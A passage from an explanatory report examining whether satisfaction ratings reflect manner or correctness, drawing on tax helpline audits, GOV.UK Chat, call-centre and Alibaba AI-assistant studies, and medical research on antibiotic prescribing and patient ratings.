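It would be natural to guess that agents gave poor answers because the agency paid them to be charming. The evaluation scheme shows something else. Supervisors scored agents as follows, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada:

| Part of the evaluation | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average call handling time | 22.50% |
| Adherence to schedule | 22.50% |
| Authentication (checking who the caller is) | 11.25% |
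| Communication | 11.25% |
| Behaviour | 10.00% |
| Completeness and accuracy of the response | 9.00% |
| Action and process | 6.75% |
| Policy and procedure | 6.75% |

Accuracy and completeness together make up 9% of the scheme, so accuracy alone counts for less. Communication and behaviour, the two headings closest to manner, add up to 21.25%, more than twice as much. The largest share, 45%, goes to speed and punctuality. Adherence to schedule meant, among other things, logging in no more than five minutes before a shift and taking calls until one minute before a break. The scheme does not include callers' satisfaction ratings.

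If marks are proportional to performance, an agent who got every answer wrong but did everything else perfectly would score 91%, more than the 88.75% for an agent who got every answer right but lost half the marks for handling time because she kept stopping to look things up. On the auditors' general test calls, agents spent an average of 17 minutes with the caller, who was on hold for more than a quarter of that time while the agent searched for information or transferred the call.

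The scheme therefore gave agents a reason to answer quickly from memory. It is harder to say whether it lowered accuracy, because the auditors did not compare agents under different schemes. Marc Brière, the president of the tax employees' union, told Castanet that pressure to answer calls promptly may be affecting the quality of the answers, and he also blamed staff cuts. The number of agents had fallen by 22% in a year. The agency spent over 130,000 hours on quality evaluations in 2024–25 but only 2,200 hours on the resulting coaching, feedback or training, less than half an hour per agent.

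This problem differs from the one that satisfaction ratings pose, but both arise because timing a call is far easier than checking an answer. In 2017 the agency was already aiming at the easier measure. Its target was to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, and that year's auditors found that it met this target by blocking a large number of calls before they joined the queue.

The agency accepted the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy more weight and promised to finish reviewing its evaluation framework by September 2026. It had also cut quality checks from eight to five per agent per month in July 2025 to save money. Access has meanwhile improved. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that the contact centres answered over 75% of individual callers in the 2026 tax season. Easier access should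 please callers, so satisfaction could rise even if the answers stayed the same.

### What callers say about courtesy and accuracy

The Canada Revenue Agency also runs a yearly survey that asks about courtesy and accuracy separately. For the *2023-2024 CRA Annual Corporate Research* (2024), a polling firm phoned 2,400 members of the public in late 2023. It asked the 882 who had dealt with the agency in the past year to rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 10. About half of these people had most recently dealt with the agency by telephone.

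| Statement | Public scoring 8–10 | Small businesses scoring 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| The representative was professional | 77% | 65% |
| The representative was courteous | 74% | 65% |
| The information was accurate | 67% | 67% |
| The information was complete | 64% | 64% |
| The representative took time to understand my situation | 62% | 55% |
| The information was easy to understand | 60% | 61% |
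| The service was timely | 53% | 59% |
| The service was easy to access | 46% | 59% |

Members of the public rated courtesy somewhat higher than accuracy, and both much higher than access. The small businesses, 442 of them from a non-random online panel, rated accuracy about as highly as courtesy. The surveys therefore show that people mostly believed they got accurate information.

Only 1% of the public refused to say whether the information was accurate or said they didn't know, and another 5% said the question did not apply. Of the rest, some will have been able to check, for example because a refund arrived or a login worked. The others must have relied on something else, such as how sure the agent sounded or what they already believed. It isn't clear from the survey which they relied on, but the halo effect is one possible explanation.

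The agency averages the scores for the eight statements into a "service satisfaction index". Accuracy makes up one-eighth of the index, while three of the eight statements are about the representative's manner. If the public's average score for accuracy fell from 8.1 to 5.1 and the other scores stayed the same, the index would fall by less than 0.4 points. Because the index includes both courtesy and accuracy, its correlation with either one would be weak evidence of what makes people satisfied.

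The agency's focus groups provide better evidence on that question, though they cannot supply numbers. The Canada Revenue Agency's *2023-2024 Contact Centre Focus Groups Client Service Priorities When Contacting the CRA* (2024) draws on discussions with 76 people who had called the agency in the past year and had not been completely satisfied. They included ordinary taxpayers, small business owners, and tax professionals who call on behalf of clients.

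Waiting annoyed callers most consistently. They commonly described holds of one to four hours, and a long wait made them less forgiving if the agent then handled the call badly. Some said that cutting waits was the most important thing the agency could do. Callers also cared about information they thought was wrong or incomplete, and about manner. They expected politeness and respect as a minimum, but also wanted agents to be patient, listen and ask follow-up questions, which are partly ways of getting the answer right, as the library studies found.

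Some participants had rung again because they did not trust the first answer, and others because they had not liked the first agent. Agents varied a good deal in both their answers and their manner. Ringing again is a crude way to test an answer, since two agents who contradict each other cannot both be right. But callers who reach a warm and confident agent have less reason to doubt the answer and ring again.

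The tax professionals were the most critical of agents' knowledge. Many complained that front-line agents knew too little, and several thought agents had become less knowledgeable in recent years. Tax professionals often call about harder matters, so they may get worse answers than other callers. They are also much better able to recognise a bad answer. The same pattern appeared at library desks, where more experienced users put more weight on expertise.

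Most participants were glad to be transferred to someone who knew more, provided it happened quickly. One small business owner had started asking front-line agents a trick question, sure that they could not answer it, to get transferred sooner. In the Ontario library chats, by contrast, users who were passed to another operator gave much lower ratings. The difference may be that taxpayers have more at stake, or that people resent a transfer while they wait but value it once they have the answer.

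The researchers recruited only callers who were less than fully satisfied, so the groups excluded anyone who had received a wrong answer but was fully satisfied. Those callers would matter most for deciding whether courtesy hides errors.

### Inspections of the American tax line

In the United States, inspectors have scored the manner and accuracy of Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agents without relying on callers' opinions. In their 2003 sample, agents were professional and timely in at least 98% of calls but accurate in 73%. In 2004, agents gave accurate answers in 200 of 322 calls, or 62%.

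If the two 2003 scores cover the same calls, 27 in every 100 callers got an inaccurate answer and at most 2 met an unprofessional agent, so at least 25 got an inaccurate answer from a professional agent. This is strong evidence that good manner and poor accuracy can occur together on a large scale. Because nearly every agent was professional, callers also couldn't use manner to tell when an answer might be wrong.

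However, these are inspectors' scores, not satisfaction ratings. They show how agents treated callers and what information they gave, but not whether the misinformed quarter were less satisfied than the rest.

In June 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, published its latest inspection, *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues*. Auditors listened to 200 calls recorded on five telephone lines between February and May 2025. They found inaccurate information in 14 calls (7%) and a lack of courtesy in 7 (3.5%).

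The accuracy figures of 62% and 93%, two decades apart, are weak evidence of an improvement that large, because the five lines in the new sample mostly handle the caller's own affairs, such as a balance due, the status of a refund or a stolen identity. In Canada, agents did far better on individual callers' accounts than on general tax questions, and the same may be true in the United States. The recent American figures are close to the 92% and 96% that the Canada Revenue Agency claims for its own mix of calls.

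In 22 of the calls in the American sample, the line dropped, the agent hung up, or the agent promised a transfer that never happened, and in another 20 instances the caller spent too long on hold. These were the most common failures, and they concerned neither manner nor correctness. An agent can be courteous and accurate and still leave the problem unresolved because the line drops. Counting every fault, TIGTA judged that 52 of the 200 calls fell short, and estimated that about a million callers on these lines had received poor service over the three months.

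In an earlier inspection, from October 2025, TIGTA scored 831 calls for professionalism only. It concluded that taxpayers generally received courteous and professional service, although 15% of the calls were cut off. That was a fair conclusion about manner, but an inspection of manner alone would also have given the IRS nearly full marks in 2003.

From October 2020 to July 2025, the IRS's internal reviews repeatedly found the same faults, including bad transfers, incomplete research and discourtesy. Managers typically respond by assigning the agent a training video or a job aid. TIGTA asked the IRS to find out why the faults recur. Their recurrence suggests that measuring the right things is not enough to improve them.

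### GOV.UK Chat

A chatbot can be equally polite to everyone, so differences in courtesy should affect its ratings less than those of human agents. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the roughly 80,000 pages of guidance on the British government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, has measured the chatbot's accuracy and its users' satisfaction separately.

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes a private trial with 1,000 invited users. Nearly 70% of them found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two later public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about taxes, benefits, visas and other services.

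Accuracy rose from 76% to 90% between the two pilots, which daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve* attributes to newer language models and the service's own data science. The better models were also slower, taking 10.7 seconds on average to reply. The satisfaction figures are less certain. *UK's AI chatbot proves smarter but hits a fundamental tech wall* (2026) states that 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, but qualifies both figures with "reportedly".

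If those figures are right, GOV.UK Chat reverses the Canadian headline, because its answers were accurate more often than its users were satisfied. The figures are weak evidence that satisfaction stayed at about 65% from the first trial onwards while the answers improved, because the first trial had different users, its accuracy has to be considered separately from the pilots', and the later satisfaction figure is second-hand. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* describes satisfaction as improving.

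Satisfaction might lag behind accuracy partly because the chatbot doesn't always answer. Government Transformation reports that it answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies only to the answers it gives, then out of 100 such questions about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a faulty one and 12 get none. People who get no answer will probably be dissatisfied, even when the chatbot is right not to give one, while those who get a faulty answer may be quite satisfied.

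Speed is another reason, and the evidence for it is closer to an experiment. Most users found the 10.7-second wait acceptable, but satisfaction was higher when the testers simulated faster replies. A developer who cared only about satisfaction would therefore have had a reason to return to a faster, less accurate model. The Government Digital Service chose the slower, more accurate one, though it is looking for ways to speed it up. Nobody seems to have tested how much accuracy users would knowingly give up to save a few seconds.

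The chatbot was added to the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, reports that in the first weeks more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions and that performance matched the recent pilot. People in research sessions said they liked asking in plain English, getting a clear starting point without feeling overwhelmed, and having direct links to the official guidance. The links let users check at once whether an answer is correct, but only if they click on them, and someone who wanted to read the guidance might not have asked a chatbot.

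The launch prompted outside tests. Dan Neidle, the founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot whether a £1,000 pay rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot said he would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. Parents actually lose the benefit above £100,000. When he asked about selling two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300, the chatbot brought up capital gains tax, which does not apply to a MacBook.

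Neidle is an expert who was looking for faults, so his examples don't show how often the chatbot is wrong, but they do show what a mistake looks like to the user. The childcare answer was clear and gave a reason, and a parent who didn't already know about the limit would have had no cause to mark it down. An accuracy rate also counts minor and serious errors equally. LBC explains the missing 10% as answers that did not match official guidance in every detail, and Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* mentions omissions. Leaving out a minor exception and denying that an income limit exists would both count against the 90%, though only the denial is likely to make a family lose its childcare support.

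Ian Murray, the minister responsible, called the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context". That may be true, but testing it would require putting the same questions to the chatbot and to human advisers. Comparing the chatbot's 90% with the 17% from Canada would be as misleading as comparing that 17% with the 77% of callers who were satisfied.

### The Canadian agency's chatbots

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada put six tax questions, two on each of three subjects, to Charlie, the chatbot on the Canada Revenue Agency's website. Charlie answered two of them accurately, in short replies with little context. Publicly available general-purpose AI tools got five of the six right. Six questions are too few to rank the tools reliably.

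Charlie's score probably had little effect on how people rated the agency, since almost none of the people in the 2024 focus groups had noticed or used Charlie. The agency has since been promoting a newer chatbot built on generative AI, and in its response to the audit it promised that this chatbot would cover more topics from November 2025. The aim was to help people with general tax questions, which the agency's human agents most often got wrong and where users are least able to tell whether an answer is wrong.

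## Commercial call centres and complaint desks

Many people who call a company want something specific, such as a working internet connection, a changed flight or a refund, and can usually soon see whether they got it. A taxpayer may never learn that an agent misinformed her. Ratings of commercial calls should therefore follow resolution more closely than ratings of tax helplines do, and there is good evidence that they do. But in two recent experiments at Alibaba, ratings rose and fell with no matching change in how many customers came back with the same problem.

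### What telecom customers report

Ribeiro and Rodrigues (2022), in *What determines satisfaction with call centers?*, analysed 2,236 interactions with the call centres of the largest British telecom operators. They used multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with satisfaction while holding the others constant. Resolving the problem had the greatest impact, followed by the will to solve it.

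This counts against the idea that customers mainly reward manner. The second factor, willingness, is harder to classify. Customers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the agent's tone and from what he offers to do, which makes it partly manner and partly effort. A customer whose phone now works may also remember the agent as more willing than he was.

Vermaat, in *The determinants of customer satisfaction and possible moderating effects*, used a much larger Dutch dataset of 314,472 surveys that a telecom provider collected between 2015 and 2018, and also found that the solution had a significant effect on satisfaction. With that many surveys, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, so this supports the direction of the British result more than its size.

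The halo effect weakens both cases, since the same customer reports the resolution and the satisfaction. Suppose agents have promised 1,000 customers a repair next week. Half the customers spoke to a kind agent, and 90% of them say they are satisfied and 90% tick "resolved". The other half spoke to a curt agent, and only 50% of them give each answer. Even if the two answers are unrelated within each group, 76% of all customers who tick "resolved" will be satisfied, compared with 57% of those who don't. A researcher would find that reported resolution predicts satisfaction even though no repair had taken place. Adding a question about the agent's manner to the regression would remove this false link only to the extent that the question captures the customer's general impression.

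A survey's design can also make it less likely to measure correctness. Ofcom's *Quality of customer service*, a British regulator's survey of landline, mobile, broadband and pay TV customers, cut its list of service attributes from 20 to 16 after a regression showed which ones best predicted satisfaction. This is a sensible way to shorten a questionnaire, but it would tend to drop accuracy if customers can't tell whether advice was accurate, because accuracy would then be likely to predict satisfaction poorly.

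### What happens when luck picks the agent

One way to check customers' reports of whether their problem was solved is to see if they ring again. Orellana, Magga and colleagues (2024) did this for a LATAM Airlines phone line that mostly handled flight changes for Spanish-speaking customers, in *Estimating causal effects of customer satisfaction on downstream metrics*. After the call, customers could say whether the agent had solved their problem and score their satisfaction from 0 to 5. The researchers checked whether the customer, or anyone linked to the same phone numbers, rang again within 24 hours.

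Their published counts cover about 81,700 calls with a survey response. Of the customers who said their problem was solved, 18% rang again within a day. Of those who said it wasn't, 40% did. So the reports contain real information, but nearly one in five "resolved" calls led to another one. (Some of those will have been about something else.)

This gap of 22 percentage points could still mislead. An angry customer may be quicker both to tick "not resolved" and to ring again, whatever the agent did. Orellana and colleagues therefore used the fact that customers don't choose their agent, since each call goes to the first free agent certified for that line. Their method works as follows:

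1. Compare only calls that began within the same 20 minutes. Agents certified for several lines come and go as the other lines get busy, and difficult calls may cluster at certain times of day. Within a short window, which agent a customer gets is close to random.
2. Score each agent by how often his *other* customers said he had solved their problem. Leaving out the current call means that this customer's mood can't affect the score.
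3. Measure how much more often customers report a solution when luck gives them a high-scoring agent. If an agent's other customers report a solution 10 percentage points more often, this customer is about 6.3 points more likely to report one.
4. Measure how much less often the same customers ring again, which by the published estimates comes to about 4.1 points.
5. Divide the second number by the first. The result, about 0.66, is the estimated effect of moving a customer from "not resolved" to "resolved".

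When customers report that their problem was resolved, the chance of another call falls by about 66 percentage points, three times the simple gap of 22 points. The paper's introduction gives the figures as 68% and 21%, and it attributes the decrease to a change "from resolved to non-resolved", which is backwards. The regression results show that customers call again less when they report that the agent has solved their problem.

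The estimated fall of 66 percentage points in repeat calling is hard to take literally, because only 40% of customers who reported an unsolved problem rang again. The estimate could be right for a minority of customers who would almost certainly have rung again after a bad call and whose answer on whether the problem was solved depended on which agent they got. Or good agents may prevent repeat calls in ways that a yes-or-no question misses, such as by explaining what will happen next. In that case, step 5 attributes too much of the reduction to reported resolution.

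The direction of the effect is more certain, and it matters more for whether perceived resolution is a valid measure. Agents with high scores had considerably fewer repeat calls than other agents, and most of the effect remained when the researchers counted repeat calls over a whole week. If customers' reports reflected only their own mood, high-scoring agents would have had no fewer repeat calls than the rest.

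This doesn't settle whether customers were responding to the agent's manner or to the solution. When Orellana and colleagues repeated the analysis with satisfaction scores in place of resolution, the result was almost the same, a fall of 69 points for a move from the lowest score to the highest. Agents who solve more problems presumably also please more people, and the method can't separate the two. A charming agent might prevent a second call by persuading the customer that the problem is solved, though a customer whose flight change never went through would probably find out within the week.

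Satisfaction told the airline less about other things. Customers who gave the top score filed about 5 percentage points fewer claims over the next 28 days than those who gave the lowest. When the researchers used only the differences due to the luck of the agent, the estimate shrank to 1.5 points, and its margin of error included zero. (It also included a fall of more than 4 points, so this is weak evidence that satisfaction has no effect.)

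Customers who gave one call the top score also tended to score their next call higher, by about 17% of the scale. But getting a good first agent by chance raised the next score by only about 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that part of any satisfaction rating reflects the customer rather than the call, since some people rate more generously and some have easier problems.

### What complainants count as fair

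Complaint desks let researchers separate the outcome from the treatment more clearly, because a complainant usually wants something specific. A man who receives a broken kettle from a shop may judge whether he got a fair outcome, such as a refund (distributive justice). He may also judge the procedure, such as having to fill in three forms and wait a month. Finally, he may judge how the staff treated him (interactional justice), which is closest to manner.

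Orsingher, Valentini and de Angelis (2009), in *A meta-analysis of satisfaction with complaint handling in services*, combined 60 independent studies. The fairness of the outcome, such as a refund, affected satisfaction most. Personal treatment, such as politeness, came second, and procedure had only a weak effect.

In surveys, the same person judges fairness and gives the rating, so these results share the weakness of the telecom regression. Experiments reduce the problem because the researchers decide what the complainant gets. Pizzi, Forti and colleagues combined such experiments in *Antecedents and Consequences of Service Recovery Process in Experimental Studies* (2008) and again found that outcome had the largest effect, but personal treatment fell to third place, behind procedure. Treatment and procedure both mattered more in American studies than elsewhere. Pizzi and colleagues also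 warn that researchers in this field rarely repeat one another's designs, which makes the estimated effect sizes fragile. Orsingher worked on both meta-analyses, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement that outcome matters most is still good evidence that manner isn't what complainants reward most.

In these studies, a fair outcome is one that the complainant considers fair, so the findings are not evidence that complainants reward correctness. If a customer broke his kettle himself and the guarantee doesn't cover it, the correct answer is no, and he may well rate that answer poorly. An agent who refunds everybody will get better ratings than one who applies the rules accurately. This makes ratings a poor measure of correctness, as does the separate problem of charming agents who give wrong advice.

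Gelbrich and Roschk (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses*, distinguish satisfaction with how a company handled one complaint from cumulative satisfaction with the company. In their model, compensation, employees' behaviour and the company's procedures shape the three judgments of fairness. These judgments shape both kinds of satisfaction, which influence what customers intend to do. A survey straight after a call mostly asks about the single complaint. A customer could be pleased with her refund but still think badly of the company because she needed one.

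Manner may matter more for whether people stay. Keiningham, Aksoy and colleagues (2006), in *Call center satisfaction and customer retention in a co‐branded service context*, followed members of a large American nonprofit who had bought insurance through it and whose calls had been escalated. Of four dimensions of satisfaction, empathy mattered most for whether they remained members. None of the four significantly predicted whether they kept the insurance. With only 88 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the other dimensions. But unlike most studies of manner, it recorded what members did rather than what they said.

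### Listening to recorded calls

Researchers can also score recordings instead of relying on the customer's opinion. Clark (2011), in *Communication Strategies of Call Center Agents*, studied a financial services call centre in Singapore. He used a first sample of 75 calls, and discussions with agents and managers, to list what agents do in conversation. He then searched 1,560 calls for those in which the customer put the agent under stress, and scored these for courtesy, efficiency and effectiveness.

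Clark identified ten strategies and grouped them into solidarity building, which establishes a cooperative relationship with the caller, and conversational control, which agents use to steer the call. Solidarity building predicted courtesy, and conversational control predicted efficiency. Both predicted effectiveness, after Clark allowed for differences in the agents' emotional intelligence, communication skills and background.

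At this call centre, friendlier calls were more effective, and friendliness had no significant effect on efficiency. Agents who steered the conversation made calls more effective but less courteous. Managers who rewarded courtesy alone would therefore discourage them from doing so. There was a similar worry about clarifying questions in the Ontario library chats.

Clark's scores come from listeners rather than callers, which removes the caller's mood from the results. But listeners are open to a halo effect too. And the sample consists of stressful calls, where an agent who loses control of the conversation probably does more harm than in a routine one.

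### AI suggestions for human agents

When a company gives some of its agents an AI assistant, the assistant changes how they write and how they diagnose problems. Researchers can then see whether satisfaction ratings and problem resolution change together.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to small American businesses. An AI assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent decided what to send. Its developers had trained it on conversations by top agents and adjusted it to favour replies that expressed empathy. Most agents who received it got it at different times in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those who didn't.

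| Measure | Before the assistant | Change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Average length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | −0.12 points (no real change) |

The net promoter score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who wouldn't. The 15% gain came mainly from agents handling more chats in the same time. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both stayed about the same, so these averages can't show whether satisfaction follows resolution. A tool designed to add empathy didn't raise satisfaction, which is mild evidence against a strong effect of manner, but satisfaction was already high and had little room to rise.

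Resolution rates and satisfaction both improved among the newest agents, and both fell slightly among the most skilled. This is what we would expect if customers rewarded solutions, but agents who solve fewer problems may also write worse messages.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, got a different result at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. In early 2024, Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The agents handled about 2.56 million chats on returns, refunds, repairs and similar matters. The researchers counted a problem as unresolved if the customer came back with the same issue within three days, which 38% did.

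Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and lowered the share of dissatisfied ratings by 1.2 percentage points. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and the estimated effect of using them was larger, with a rise of 0.18 points in the average rating and a fall of 5.4 percentage points in the share of dissatisfied ratings. Yet the assistant had practically no effect on how many customers came back.

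Ni and colleagues' convincing explanation is that Alibaba's rules fixed what agents could offer, and the assistant didn't change them. Agents who used it replied faster and took more initiative, while customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures. Customers had a smoother conversation but usually got the same refund or refusal, so their ratings reflected how agents handled the chat, including its speed.

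This helps explain why the airline and Taobao gave such different results. Flight-change agents may differ a lot in their ability to find a solution, so their ratings and repeat calls are correlated. On Taobao, the rules limited how much better any agent could do, so ratings depended mostly on the conversation.

The agents with the lowest previous ratings gained the most, 0.81 points, again with no significant change in repeat contact. The best-rated fifth lost 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back, many within ten minutes. Part of this pattern may arise because people picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average later. But Ni and colleagues found that the best-rated agents spent longer in other chats and answered more slowly when they used the assistant, which would annoy customers and leave problems unresolved.

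### Automated agents on Taobao

Alibaba later tested a system that talks to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The AI handled only standardised problems, about 6% of all chats. A human supervised each of these chats and could take over at any time. Monitoring software also called the supervisor in when the AI couldn't handle the problem or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers in the control group handled the same kinds of chat without the AI.

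For these standardised problems, the AI shortened chats on Taobao by 17%, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same issue within seven days. Ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five despite the greater speed, whereas users of GOV.UK Chat had been more satisfied with faster replies.

Wang and colleagues then grouped the AI's chats by what happened in them and compared each group with similar chats that humans had handled from start to finish.

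| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| The software called the supervisor because the AI was out of its depth | 44.1% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The software called the supervisor because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |

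When the AI finished alone, ratings fell by 0.86 points, although no more customers contacted the service again. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the AI's communication style rather than to worse solutions. When supervisors stepped in early, customers may have contacted the service again less often than usual, but they still gave lower ratings. Both results suggest that a service can solve as many problems as before and still get worse ratings because customers dislike how it talks to them. Some customers may also dislike dealing with a machine, however well it writes.

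When supervisors took over chats with frustrated customers, they showed about as much empathy as in other takeovers, according to a language model that scored their messages. But they sent fewer messages and did less to find out what was wrong or propose a solution. These chats got the worst ratings and the most repeat contact, which suggests that empathy did not make up for doing less to solve the problem. However, these customers were already annoyed when the supervisor arrived.

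Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI, but it didn't randomly assign chats to these four groups, and matching can't remove every difference between the groups. The overall fall of 0.41 points is therefore more reliable than the group comparisons. But it comes from a mid-2024 system, and newer systems may have a better manner.

### When silence counts as a solution

Both Alibaba experiments count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't contact support again. This measure is cheap, covers every chat and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But customers may also stay silent because they have given up, bought a replacement elsewhere or believed a wrong answer.

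Customers giving up is a particular danger with automated agents. In the Taobao experiment with the automated agent, 43% of customers came back within seven days and 57% did not. Human workers would produce the same figures if, out of every 100 customers, they solved the problems of 55 and 2 gave up. An AI would also produce them if it solved only 47 and 10 gave up. The repeat contact rate would not show that the AI was worse.

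Something like this could explain part of the low ratings for chats the AI finished alone. A customer who gives up after two useless replies makes the chat very short, and may leave before the software detects a problem. Her chat would then count as one the AI finished alone and, if she never returned, as a success. Wang and colleagues may still be right that style explains the fall in ratings, but repeat contact can't show that the AI solved as many problems as a person would have.

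At the airline, 45% of customers who didn't answer the survey rang again within a day, compared with 25% of those who did. Some of those who didn't answer had probably been cut off before they could, and others may have hung up in disgust. If the airline had treated its survey as representative, it would have thought its agents were solving many more problems than they were.

A company can often measure resolution better with records it already holds. Alibaba knows whether a refund reached the customer's account, and an airline knows whether the passenger has a seat on the new flight. For problems that leave no such record, the company could call a random sample of the customers who never came back and ask what happened. Accurate measurement matters most when payment depends on it. If a company pays for an automated agent per resolved chat and counts silence as resolution, the supplier earns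 the same from a customer who gives up as from one whose problem is solved.

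## Medical advice from clinicians and chatbots

Medical advice, like tax advice, is harder for the recipient to judge than help with a refund or a broken internet connection. A patient who gets over a cough can't tell whether the treatment cured it, because most coughs go away by themselves. But doctors keep records and follow guidelines, so researchers can compare the care a patient received with a standard that doesn't depend on the patient's opinion.

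### Technical and interpersonal care

Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied the quality of health care, divided care into structure (such as buildings and equipment), process (what clinicians do) and outcome (what happens to the patient). *Patient Satisfaction with Primary Health Care* summarises his model, in which process has a technical side and an interpersonal side. Technical care means diagnosing and treating the illness properly, which is close to what we have called correctness, while interpersonal care is close to manner. A doctor who prescribes the right tablet for high blood pressure without looking up from her screen gives good technical care and poor interpersonal care.

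According to *Determinants of patient satisfaction with outpatient health services*, Donabedian considered satisfaction both an aim of care and a means to better health, since a satisfied patient is more likely to follow advice. This gives clinicians a good reason to care about manner. It also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a patient who is satisfied with bad advice is presumably more likely to follow it.

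### Ratings compared with medical records

In *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, Chang and colleagues (2006) studied 236 people aged 65 or over, all at risk of declining health, who belonged to two American managed care organisations. The patients rated their health care overall and answered questions about how well their providers communicated. The researchers used medical records and interviews to check whether clinicians had given these patients the recommended care over 13 months. They had 207 usable indicators for 22 conditions, including pneumonia, heart disease and urinary incontinence.

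The patients rated their care at 9 out of 10 on average but received 55% of the recommended care, according to RAND (2006), which led the study with two partners. Like the averages from Canada's tax line, these averages alone are not enough to establish whether satisfaction follows correctness. Chang and colleagues therefore ran a regression that adjusted for patient and clinical factors. Patients who reported better communication gave higher overall ratings, but the technical quality of care had no significant association with the ratings.

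This study is some of the best evidence that ratings follow manner more closely than correctness, because the researchers judged technical quality independently, mostly from records, for the same patients who gave the ratings. But the comparison favours communication, because the patients supplied both the communication score and the overall rating, and a halo effect may have strengthened the link between the two.

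The sample of 236 patients was also fairly small. A study of that size will usually detect a simple correlation of 0.2 but miss one of 0.1. Chang and colleagues can therefore rule out a strong link between ratings and technical quality, but not a weak one. They also warn that the result may not apply to younger patients or people with other kinds of insurance.

Many of the failures were presumably things clinicians left out, and a patient may not know that his doctor should have ordered a test.

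Patients care about how competent a provider seems. Birhanu, Assefa and colleagues (2010), in *Determinants of satisfaction with health care provider interactions at health centres*, interviewed 768 outpatients at six health centres in Ethiopia and found that both perceived empathy and perceived technical competence predicted satisfaction. They started with eight questions about competence but kept only one for the analysis, which asked whether the provider had carried out a thorough physical examination. Patients can see that for themselves, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the provider drew the right conclusion from the examination, and the researchers did not check this.

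*Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities*, a study of clinics in Ghana, reports that technically assessed quality had a correlation of −0.10 with patients' ratings and 0.46 with staff's ratings. This gives no reason to think that patients could identify the good clinics, though the negative correlation is too weak to suggest that they preferred bad ones. The staff evidently knew something about how good their own clinics were.

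Asking patients separate questions about a doctor may not solve the problem, as the halo experiments suggest. Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007) note that patients tend to respond to a physician as a whole, so the scores they give for different behaviours are highly correlated.

### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Remote consultations are the part of medicine most like a helpline, because the patient speaks to a stranger for a few minutes and often rates the doctor immediately afterwards. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) studied such consultations on an American telemedicine service. Viruses cause most respiratory tract infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses.

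The researchers analysed 8,437 visits, and patients received an antibiotic in 66% of them. A paediatrician interviewed in WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles* said this was about twice the clinically appropriate rate. Of the patients who got no prescription, 72% gave five stars, compared with 86% of those who got a medicine other than an antibiotic and 90% of those who got an antibiotic. No other factor the researchers examined was as strongly associated with satisfaction.

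Individual doctors prescribed antibiotics in 19% to 90% of visits, and those who prescribed them more often had higher ratings. Paul Sax, an infectious disease specialist, gives the correlation as 0.41 in NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018). Few doctors with low prescribing rates reached even the middle of the satisfaction ranking. To get into the top quarter, a doctor had to prescribe antibiotics in at least half of visits.

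A patient who is prescribed an antibiotic has received something he wanted, which is different from both manner and correctness. A doctor can prescribe an antibiotic curtly or refuse one kindly, and many of these patients didn't need one. The patient may also count the antibiotic as a solution to his problem, especially if he gets better a few days later, though he probably would have recovered without it. Prescribing it does come close to one part of manner, agreement, because the doctor is in effect telling the patient that he was right to want it.

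"Granted request" is an inference, because the comparison uses what doctors prescribed, not what patients asked for. Patients who received antibiotics may also have been more ill, and more grateful for any treatment. Sax mentions an earlier study that makes this less likely to be the full explanation. It compared immediate antibiotics with delayed ones and with none, and patients who got them immediately were more likely to be very satisfied, although they fared no better medically. He also concedes that not every study finds such an effect.

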